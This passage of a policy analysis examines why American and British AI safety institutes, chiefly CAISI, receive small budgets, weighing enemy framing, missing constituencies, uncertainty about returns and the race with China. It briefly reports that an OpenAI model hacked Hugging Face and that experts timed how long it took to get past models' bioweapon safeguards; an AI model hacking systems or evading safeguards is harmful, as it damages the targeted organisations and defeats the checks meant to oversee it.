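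For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS, nearly double the 2026 amount. The House bill provides all of it and cuts NIST's research programs by $119 million, or about 14 percent, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The administration had asked for a NIST cut almost as large. The Senate bill gives BIS $414.2 million, a 76 percent increase. Both parties justify the bureau by pointing to enemies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans say the money protects against "foreign adversaries", and the House Democrats mention "hostile nations". Neither party's summary gives a figure for CAISI.

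BIS and CAISI differ in many ways besides whether they have an enemy. BIS licenses and polices a wide range of goods other than chips. This work takes investigators and licensing officers, while CAISI tests models with their developers' cooperation and can do so with a smaller staff. BIS is decades old and has its own line in the bill. CAISI dates from 2023, and its funding appears only in the explanatory statement, as part of NIST's funding. Export controls also protect a commercial and military lead over China, which many members of Congress value whatever they think about catastrophe.

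BIS also had a visible failure. MacKenzie cites reports that the bureau's lack of money contributed to widespread smuggling of American chips into China. CAISI has had no such failure to point to, and if its tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody may find out until someone uses it.

Most of these differences are old, so they can explain why BIS is larger than CAISI, but not why BIS's budget would grow by three-quarters or more in a single year while NIST's research shrinks. The most likely recent cause is the fight over chips. But that fight gave Congress an enemy, a documented failure and a rival to stay ahead of at about the same time, and the budget figures can't show which of them mattered most.

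The same Senate bill also gives $6.2 billion, 15 times the amount for BIS, to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which manages fisheries and forecasts the weather, including hurricanes. A budget can therefore be large without an enemy, though having one may help it grow quickly.

### From "safety" to "security"

In 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. UK AISI replaced it with "security" in February, and ministers emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crime when making the case for the institute. CAISI replaced it with "standards" and "innovation" in June. If the lack of an enemy had been holding these budgets down, the British one in particular should have risen after the change.

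The British plans show no sign of that. In the plans, which DSIT published eight months after the renaming, the institute's budget dips after the first year and then stays flat until 2030. DSIT's total research budget grows faster than inflation over the same period, so the institute's share of it will shrink. The figures start in April 2025, two months after the renaming, so they can't show whether the new name brought an initial increase. Ministers might also have cut the budget further under the old name.

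The American case is a weaker test, because "standards" and "innovation" don't suggest an enemy. Even so, the fiscal 2026 ceiling means the change can't have raised the center's funding by more than $10 million, whatever it received before. BIS gained about $47 million in the same law.

A new name changes little if the work stays much the same, and Congress may respond more to an actual adversary, such as a smuggling network, than to the word "security". But focusing on an enemy also affects how the money is spent. The increase for BIS would help it catch smugglers, but would not help prevent an American company from losing control of its own model. Officials who win a budget by pointing to hostile states may find it hard to spend the money on preventing accidents at home.

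## The view that no agency, industry or district depends on the money

On this view, AI safety gets little money because almost nobody's job, profits or re-election depends on it. A program needs a constituency, an organized group that gains from it and argues for it each year when Congress writes the budget. Defense programs have the military services, the contractors and the towns that depend on their payrolls, while AI safety has no such group. Even if officials were fully convinced of the danger and had an enemy to point to, the money would still go to programs with better-organized supporters.

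### How a budget gains defenders

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would win a program worth $330 million. If 330 million Americans share the benefit equally, each gains a dollar, so nobody has a reason to pay for the campaign. If five contractors share it equally, each gains $66 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Large groups can overcome this problem by offering benefits only to members, as unions and professional associations do, or by finding a donor rich enough to fund the campaign. Much of the lobbying for AI safety relies on a few such donors.

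In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types, according to whether people expect the benefits and the costs each to fall on a few people or on nearly everyone.

| | A few pay | Nearly everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
| A few gain | Interest-group politics, such as labor law, which sets unions against employers | Client politics, such as a subsidy for one industry |
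| Nearly everyone gains | Entrepreneurial politics, such as pollution limits on factories | Majoritarian politics, such as Social Security |

Client politics tends to produce durable programs because those who benefit organize, while those who pay hardly notice the cost. Entrepreneurial policies are much harder to pass. The companies that would pay oppose them, and the public stays unorganized until a skilled campaigner uses a scandal to rally support, as Ralph Nader did with car safety in the 1960s.

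Government testing of AI is majoritarian in Wilson's scheme. Each American pays almost nothing for it and everyone shares the benefit, so no company has much reason to oppose it or fight for it. If the government can use the results to stop a product, the cost falls on a handful of AI companies and the politics becomes entrepreneurial. OpenAI's lobbying in June 2026 closely followed this division. Sam Altman asked Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department but opposed any requirement that the government approve models before release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Federal money for AI in science is closer to client politics, since laboratories and the companies that sell them computing power receive most of it.

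Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, explained why early advantages last. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), he argued that nobody in Congress has time to judge every program from scratch, so appropriators accept last year's budget as a base and debate small changes to it. In 1966, he, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster tested the idea on the budgets of 56 civilian agencies from 1947 to 1963. Two simple rules fitted most of the record: an agency asked for a fixed percentage of what it had received the year before, and Congress granted a fixed percentage of the request. If an agency always asks for 10 percent more than its last budget and Congress always grants 95 percent of the request, the budget grows by 4.5 percent a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). At that rate, a $10 million budget takes more than 50 years to reach $100 million.

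CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In March 2024, NIST asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, Public Knowledge (2025) notes, but Congress instead extended the 2024 funding arrangement through September 2025.

Wildavsky's rules work less well for budgets that suddenly jump. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policies often barely change for years, then shift abruptly when a crisis draws attention to them. They called this punctuated equilibrium. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects something similar for CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. He says nothing may happen for a while, until a frightening event creates sudden interest in strengthening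 CAISI. A low base is therefore a good guide to next year's budget unless a disaster happens first.

### What defense constituencies can and cannot do

In defense, the same program benefits several groups that can help one another. A military service wants a new aircraft. The contractor profits from building it and can place subcontracts in many states. Workers and mayors there ask their representatives to protect the jobs, and those representatives seek seats on the committees that oversee the military. This arrangement, which critics call an iron triangle, can keep a program going after the military no longer wants it. In 2012 the Army wanted to pause upgrades to its Abrams tanks, and its chief of staff told Congress that the Army didn't need more tanks. Congress kept paying for the work, which supported a plant in Lima, Ohio.

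Statistical studies support only parts of this account. Barry Rundquist and Thomas Carsey's *Congress and Defense Spending* (2002) tracked how military contracts were distributed among the states over several decades. States with a lot of defense business tended to gain seats on the defense committees, and those seats brought contracts, particularly when the members also belonged to the majority party. But contracts also go where the factories and skilled workers already are, so the effect of politics is hard to isolate. Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) found little sign that the Pentagon steered contracts to powerful members of Congress. In James Lindsay's research on votes about nuclear weapons, members' ideology predicted their votes much better than local contracts did.

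Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) offers a reason for the weak results. A large contract matters little to Los Angeles but a great deal to a rural county with one big employer, so how much money a district receives is a poor measure of how much it depends on that money. During and after the Second World War, military production spread from the industrial cities to places with few other industries. Thorpe found that members of Congress from such places, in both parties, were especially likely to support military spending.

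Most of this research concerns who receives defense money and who votes for it, not why the total is so large. After the Cold War, American defense spending fell by about a third from its 1980s peak, adjusted for inflation, although contractors, towns and committees had strong reasons to resist. Congress also agreed to close about a hundred major bases between 1988 and 1995, but to do so it had to let an independent commission draw up lists that members could only accept or reject whole. The level of threat seems to have driven total spending, while the constituencies slowed the cuts and saved particular programs.

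The comparison therefore doesn't show that an AI safety industry would win AI safety a budget close to defense's. But a constituency could still make a large difference to a program as small as CAISI. The earmarks for local projects in NIST's 2026 research account total 40 times CAISI's funding ceiling. A member of Congress requested each project, and a local institution wants it. CAISI has no such local support, because NIST's main sites are in Maryland and Colorado and the center's staff is too small for either state to depend on.

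### An agency without a law of its own

President Biden's administration created CAISI without an act of Congress. In November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced that it would establish the institute through NIST to carry out the department's duties under the order (Department of Commerce, *At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). NIST had expertise in measurement and a long record of working with industry. But it had no power to regulate AI companies, and a center inside NIST has to compete with older programs for money.

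Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025 but kept the institute. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it that June and described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). This gave AI companies a reason to value the center, but there was still no law establishing it, and its superiors could change its leaders and duties at will.

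They did both in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, that it decided on somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

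That was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By November it still had not named one, and Arvind Raman, NIST's director since June 30, was also running the center.

By then other officials were making the main decisions. In April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the center jointly, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Trump's June executive order then assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.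 That month the government also restricted exports of two Anthropic models. CAISI appears to have tested one of them and Fall received a technical briefing, but Transformer reports that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

Also in June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the center resume. In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and he praised the center for exposing security flaws in Chinese models. The center still published some work after the halt. NIST's list of its publications includes a draft guide on testing how much AI helps people do harm and work on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, so findings about foreign models evidently caused less difficulty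 than findings about American ones.

In October the White House planned to bring three senior CAISI officials under Kratsios and Cairncross. One official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce, The Information reported. Some people argue that closeness to the president could raise the center's profile and perhaps its funding, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The move could also make CAISI's funding harder to track. Congress usually gives Kratsios's office a single sum without dividing it among activities, according to a House Science Committee (2026) hearing document. If CAISI's work moved there permanently, CAISI could lose its $10 million budget line, which appropriators would otherwise use as the starting point for the next year's funding.

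The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced the same month, is even less established as an institution. Its leaders are Clayton, the intelligence director; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority and no budget. Its leaders control large budgets in their regular jobs and could direct some of that money to AI safety. But the force has no appropriation for anyone to defend, and a later president could end it without a vote.

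### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress had already tried to make federal agencies responsible for catastrophic risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, passed as part of the yearly defense authorization, required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of events that could seriously set back human civilization. The act listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The agencies had to report to Congress within a year and again every ten years. They also had to prepare a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and test it in an exercise.

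RAND, a research organization that runs a federally funded center for the department, published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The report treated AI as one of six hazards and concluded that the overall risk of global catastrophe would probably rise over the coming decade. CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million in each of the next two fiscal years.

The act assigned work to existing agencies and did not create an office whose survival depended on that work. FEMA's usual supporters are states and towns that need help after storms and floods, and they have little to gain from a report on supervolcanoes or AI. This fits the constituency explanation well, but one would expect the same if officials read the assessment and found the danger too uncertain to act on. A report due every ten years is also a weak way to influence a budget that Congress writes every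 year.

### Whether the weak agency or the small budget came first

An agency with no permanent leader to make its case and no law that commits Congress to its work might struggle to get a bigger budget, but a small budget might also keep the agency weak. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that policymakers get few briefings on AI, and that most of these are general and cautious, because nobody has the resources to answer their harder questions. The administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI the job of filling that gap, but the think tank argues that the assignment alone doesn't equip the center to do it. An agency that can't do such a job has few chances to be useful to the people who control its budget.

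The turmoil of 2026 can't have caused the current figure, because Congress settled on $10 million for fiscal 2026 before the White House removed Burns, stopped the model reports or gave the classified work to other agencies. Congress had chosen the same amount for fiscal 2024, when the institute was a few months old. The lack of a statute and the center's position inside NIST go back far enough to have contributed.

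More money would not have prevented all of CAISI's setbacks in 2026. A director from Anthropic would have annoyed the White House whatever CAISI's budget, and more money would not have given CAISI the NSA's secret information and legal powers. But with more staff, CAISI would have had a better claim to some of the work that went elsewhere.

Officials who had sidelined CAISI still wanted to increase its funding. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST (2026), although it wanted to cut NIST's research as a whole. Officials justified the increase mainly by the help the center would give American companies against foreign competitors, which suggests they were seeking political support from industry. CAISI also has a $10 million loan over two years from a federal fund for modernizing technology, which brings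 its total to about $15 million a year, Transformer reports. The loan is temporary and, unlike an appropriation, doesn't add to the center's base budget.

A law would protect the center from abolition by a commerce secretary, but not from Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress technical advice under a 1972 law and cost a little over $20 million a year. In 1995 Congress stopped funding it and it closed, though the law that created it is still in force. Some scientists admired the office, but few members of Congress lost anything in their states or districts when it closed. Likewise, CAISI may have unstable leadership and a flat budget because almost nobody outside it is harmed by either.

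### Possible defenders

The center seemed to be gaining powerful supporters in October 2024, when a technology trade association and an advocacy group wrote to congressional leaders asking them to establish it in law and fund it (ITI and ARI, 2024). The letter's 66 signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, and the National Retail Federation. Congress did not pass the law that year.

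The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent to House appropriators in April 2026 had 26 signers, most of them advocacy groups and think tanks. Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, the software company Workday and a few smaller firms also signed, but none of the six big AI developers that signed the 2024 letter did. The 2024 letter mainly sought a permanent legal basis, while the 2026 letter was about a single year's appropriation. Companies can also lobby without signing letters, as Altman did two months later. Even so, the richest beneficiaries did not sign a direct request for more money.

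AI companies would benefit from a well-funded CAISI. According to NIST (2026), developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can look for dangerous abilities. Companies can then correct weaknesses before criminals find them. But they have much more at stake in the rules that might follow from testing than in the testing budget, and their lobbying reflects that.

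Their interest would grow if companies had to pass a government test before selling a model. In September OpenAI moved some way toward supporting such a system. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists evaluations before deployment among the company's proposals. A developer that has to wait for a government test wants the testing agency to have enough staff. American drug companies were in that position in 1992 and accepted fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers and approve drugs faster. Such support can bring in a lot of money, but it also gives companies influence over the agency that judges them.

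Testing firms and auditors are a newer group. OpenAI backed California bills on independent evaluation and on standards for auditors, and the Accord that Trump signed in September commits companies to hiring outside auditors. The bills and the Accord could create a business that depends on AI safety rules. But its customers would be AI companies, so the auditors would lobby harder for testing requirements than for CAISI's appropriation. They would defend CAISI's budget only if they needed the center, for example because it licensed them, as a draft House bill proposes.

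Universities seem more natural allies, since they already lobby for federal research money. NIST says more than 280 organizations joined its consortium on AI safety, but the research agreements that members sign don't allow a federal laboratory to pay its partners, only to share staff and equipment with them. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the companies that gain most from public tests may be those outside the technology industry that can't design their own. There are many such companies, each with a small stake, so by Olson's reasoning few will lobby for the center.

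The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research center for AI, to work on security risks, standards and export controls. This would create a constituency more directly, because a university or other outside organization would run the center, and it would have buildings and a payroll in some member of Congress's district. New Mexico's senators, of both parties, have defended the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia for decades. The new laboratory could also turn to whatever research Congress would fund most readily, and its defenders in Congress would have little reason to object as long as the jobs stayed.

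## The view that nobody can say what more money would buy

An official who accepts the danger and has political support for acting on it may still hesitate to ask for money because nobody can say what it would achieve. The official may have any of three doubts. The first is about tractability, or how much a given amount of money or effort would reduce the risk. If nobody knows how to control a very capable AI system, more research grants may not help. The second is about absorptive capacity, or how much a field or agency can spend well at once with the people, tools and projects it has. The third is about measurement, since a testing center could help prevent a disaster without anyone being able to prove it.

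These doubts have different remedies. Higher salaries would help an agency that can't hire, but they would be wasted if the research were hopeless.

### The $100 million amendment

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorized $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice its current ceiling. It also let the Commerce Department appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president, a little under $300,000 a year.

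Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" for all the work it gave the center. His *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have raised the figure to $100 million, but he withdrew it. According to Roll Call, he told the committee that nobody could yet say exactly how much money the center needed, and he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed the cap of 15 experts, because the right number wasn't clear yet.

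The House Science Committee added to the center's work but left the $20 million unchanged. According to the committee's record, members approved amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into how models reach their answers, and on tracking how far AI can carry out AI research by itself.

Three weeks earlier, Obernolte had named a figure. On June 4 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much broader bill, which Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large AI developers and the firms that audit them. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the center would have had more to do under this draft, including licensing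 the auditors and receiving reports of serious incidents. But the larger sum depended on a bill that was much harder to pass. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Democrats attacked that provision while Republicans complained that regulation could hold back innovation.

The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, gave a different reason for waiting. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he said he fully supported the amendments to raise CAISI's funding and thought the right figure might be even higher. But he wanted to authorize the center without doing anything to "undermine future progress on the bill". The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, later said she would have supported the $100 million. So the sponsor, the chairman and the leading Democrat all favored more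 than $20 million, and at least one of them was worried about votes.

Uncertainty was also a weak reason to choose the lower figure, because appropriators can always provide less than a bill authorizes. FedScoop reports that in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year". The incident made CAISI's work look more urgent, but he couldn't have learned from it how many engineers the center needed.

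### A model of how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones puts the doubt about tractability in mathematical form in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He imagines a society that faces a single chance of extinction from AI some years from now. It can spend part of its income on reducing the risk, which leaves less to consume in the meantime. Jones counts only the lives of people already alive.

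| Term | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1 percent |
| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 0.5 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 |
| V | Value of a person's remaining life when the danger arrives, in years of income | about 120 |

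The value of life starts from the $10 million that American agencies commonly use, reduced because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives. For modest amounts of spending, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, is roughly

s ≈ φ × δ₀ × V − 1 / (ξ × T)

The first term is what people would pay to remove all the risk that money can remove. The second is a deduction that grows as spending becomes less effective. If the risk is 0.5 percent and the other inputs keep their baseline values, the first term is 0.5 × 0.005 × 120 = 0.30 and the second is 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.20. The difference is 0.10, which suggests spending 10 percent of GDP a year. Jones's exact equation gives 8.3 percent, or 15.8 percent at the baseline risk of 1 percent.

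The next table shows what happens when either measure of effectiveness changes and everything else stays at the baseline.

| Value of φ or ξ | Best yearly spending if only φ changes | Best yearly spending if only ξ changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.8% of GDP | 12.5% of GDP |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Very effective spending (ξ = 0.8) lowers the best budget slightly, because less money is needed. Ineffective spending lowers it much more, and below some level of effectiveness the best budget is zero. Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of the terms. The best budget was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

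These percentages look too high by the paper's own arithmetic. In the baseline case, Americans spend 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 each at the $85,000 of GDP per person that Jones uses. That spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to count the cost of one year's spending against the benefit of ten years' spending. If one counts the full cost, the baseline case justifies no spending, since even the first $100 million would buy only about $40 million worth of safety. The published version of Jones's paper still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most cases.

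Even with the arithmetic corrected, the right budget for CAISI depends on a guess about ξ. Nobody has experience of spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, on AI safety. The first $100 million would presumably go to the most promising work and do more good per dollar than the trillions after it. On Jones's value of life, and without discounting, that $100 million would be worth spending if it removed 1/340,000 of a 1 percent risk. An official could reasonably doubt that money can do even that, but this is a much stronger doubt than being unsure whether the right budget is $20 million or $100 million.

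Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises other problems in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* People knew what they were paying for during COVID-19, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development, and the benefits this delays or prevents have to be counted against them. Many risk estimates rely on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers may be overconfident and influenced by how the questions are framed. Jones also assumes that society chooses its spending once, though real governments can adjust theirs as they learn. Lashkari still praises the attempt and warns against abandoning important problems for lack of data.

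Other economists assume that safety spending would work. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year even if the risk were only about 1 percent. The paper assumes that this payment removes the risk completely, so it shows how much safety would be worth but gives officials who doubt that money can buy it no reason to change their minds.

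### Whether agencies could use the money

CAISI has trouble hiring. At the July hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said people who can test advanced models could easily earn more at private companies. He wanted the center to bring in talented people for "tours of duty" and said this takes resources. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) blames burdensome hiring procedures as well as uncompetitive pay, and the Federation of American Scientists makes a similar complaint about the Commerce Department's rules. A NIST advertisement for an AI research scientist at CAISI requires American citizenship, which rules out many people in the field, and says reviewers will ignore anything after the second page of a résumé.

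More money would fix only some of this. Fifteen experts at the highest permitted salary would cost about $4.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the $20 million in Obernolte's bill. The center could spend the rest on ordinary staff, computing power and outside contractors. But with $100 million and the same cap, it might have struggled to find enough people to direct the work, so his two amendments belonged together.

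The government has also made its own staff shortage worse. Axios reported in autumn 2025 that the Commerce Department had laid off between 440 and 600 people, some of them at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the firings. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, argues that the government must rebuild its expertise now. Officials who cut an agency's staff can't reasonably treat its lack of staff as a fixed limit on what it could spend.

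CAISI took a $10 million federal loan to supplement its appropriation, which suggests that it could use more money than it gets. UK AISI, which does similar work, has a budget about eight times CAISI's ceiling, so Obernolte's $100 million would have been only about a quarter more than an existing institute receives. A budget of that size might still be hard to reach in a single year, but building up over three or four years would give the center time to hire.

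Outside the government, demand for research money seems strong. UK AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million from public and private funders, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It drew hundreds of applications, and the first round supported about 60 projects. These rejections do not prove that more money would be well spent, because many of the rejected applications may have been weak or come from researchers who relabeled their existing work. The best evidence would be the number of proposals that reviewers rated worth funding but turned down only for lack of money.

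The field might not be able to absorb much larger sums. Philip Fox, who works at a Berlin think tank, estimates in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025) that the world spends less than $400 million a year on research into controlling AI. He proposes an international fund to which 11 countries would contribute 1 percent of their research spending, raising the world total almost tenfold. He expects plenty of easy gains because so little has been spent. But training a capable researcher takes years, and such a sudden increase might mostly raise the salaries of people already in the field. By contrast, raising CAISI's budget by $90 million would add less than a quarter to Fox's estimate of world spending.

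### What would count as success

Even a well-staffed center would find it hard to show that its work was useful. If no catastrophe happens, its work may have helped, or there may have been no danger. Astronomers who search for asteroids can estimate what share of the large ones they have found, but nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could go wrong.

Members of Congress care about results. At a hearing on the science budget, Babin said that "funding alone is not a measurement of success" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*). Obernolte's bill would require the Commerce Department to report each year on CAISI's goals and the metrics for judging them, but it leaves the choice of metrics to the department. CAISI could easily count the models it tests, but that metric would encourage many shallow tests when a single deep one might be worth more.

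Better measures exist for parts of the work. UK AISI has timed how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Between two models released six months apart, the time rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. This is an improvement in safety, but the companies did much of the work, so it's hard to say how much credit the institute deserves.

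Other measurements track the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent freely downloadable models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A narrower gap means safeguards on closed models protect the public for less time. Governments can act on that finding even though it doesn't show that the institute has made anyone safer.

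### Programs that get money despite doubt

Many programs with uncertain results get large budgets, which suggests that uncertainty alone does not keep budgets small. In 2025 Congress gave about $25 billion to the Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that space-based interceptors for such a shield could cost from $161 billion to $542 billion over twenty years, and many physicists doubted that it could stop a large attack. Congress also kept giving the Transportation Security Administration billions of dollars a year after undercover testers in 2015 got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

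Supporters of both programs can point to enemies, and many people depend on the money, so the programs show only that doubt alone doesn't stop a program with other advantages. A British case is more like AI safety. The ministry that plans to hold UK AISI's budget flat until 2030 also plans to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose projects may well fail. British ministers evidently accept uncertain results when they hope for new technology. They might think that a successful invention is at least visible, unlike a prevented disaster.

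American lawmakers can also propose a large sum for an untried program. Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, reports that in September 2026, after attacks on water systems, Representative Josh Gottheimer and several colleagues from both parties proposed a $100 million pilot program to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to the most advanced AI models for cyberdefense. Proposing a program is much easier than funding it, so this is weak evidence about budgets, but it does show that lawmakers don't always wait to learn the right amount before putting a figure in a bill.

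### Whether uncertainty is the cause

Obernolte may sincerely not have known the exact figure, but he had backed $100 million three weeks earlier and returned to about that number a month later. The administration had asked for $28 million. All the figures under discussion were at least twice what CAISI was getting. People who disagree about whether a budget should double or grow tenfold still agree that it should grow. Their disagreement can explain a delay in choosing a number, but not why the ceiling stayed at $10 million for three years.

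An official held back mainly by uncertainty would also try to reduce it. Obernolte's bill allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study how much money the center needs. Members were willing to require a study on another subject. At the same meeting, the committee approved another Obernolte amendment, to a bill on data centers, that orders the Comptroller General to assess liquid cooling for AI computers.

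Uncertainty is a more plausible obstacle to very large budgets. A government considering spending 1 percent of GDP on AI safety would need to know whether the research works, and nobody can tell it. But a small amount of early spending can help answer that question. Suppose a research program would cost $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of producing $5 billion in benefits, and otherwise none. The expected benefit is only $500 million, so the program isn't worth funding on its own. But if a $50 million pilot would reveal in advance whether the program will work, the government could fund the program only in that case. It would then have a one-in-ten chance of gaining $4 billion after paying for the program, worth $400 million on average, or eight times the cost of the pilot.

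Real pilots give less certain answers, and findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next. Fox argues that even the failure of a serious effort to control AI would be useful, because politicians could take it into account in their decisions. But researchers need time to produce an answer, so a government that waits for certainty before funding them could face the danger without one.

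## The view that governments fear falling behind and listen to the industry

Governments may also hold back on AI safety because they fear that if they slow down to make their systems safe, a less careful country will build the most powerful AI first and gain wealth and military strength from it. A related explanation is that governments listen to the AI industry, which has enormous sums at stake and easy access to politicians. The two explanations often go together because companies that oppose regulation tend to cite China, but a government that feared China would resist slowing down even if no company lobbied it.

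### The official case

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

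Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said in June that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) also gives a more concrete version from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Mast said that if the United States has a new model six days before China does, it can spend those days finding and fixing its own security holes, whereas China could use a six-day lead to exploit American ones.

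Two weeks after his first remarks, Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also compared the warnings about AI to climate change and other "hoaxes". His remarks are therefore poor evidence for the competitive explanation, because someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to fund safety even without a rival. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that his allies also call the warnings overblown or self-serving.

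Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, makes the more economic argument that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025). Vance still held this view in September 2026, when he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

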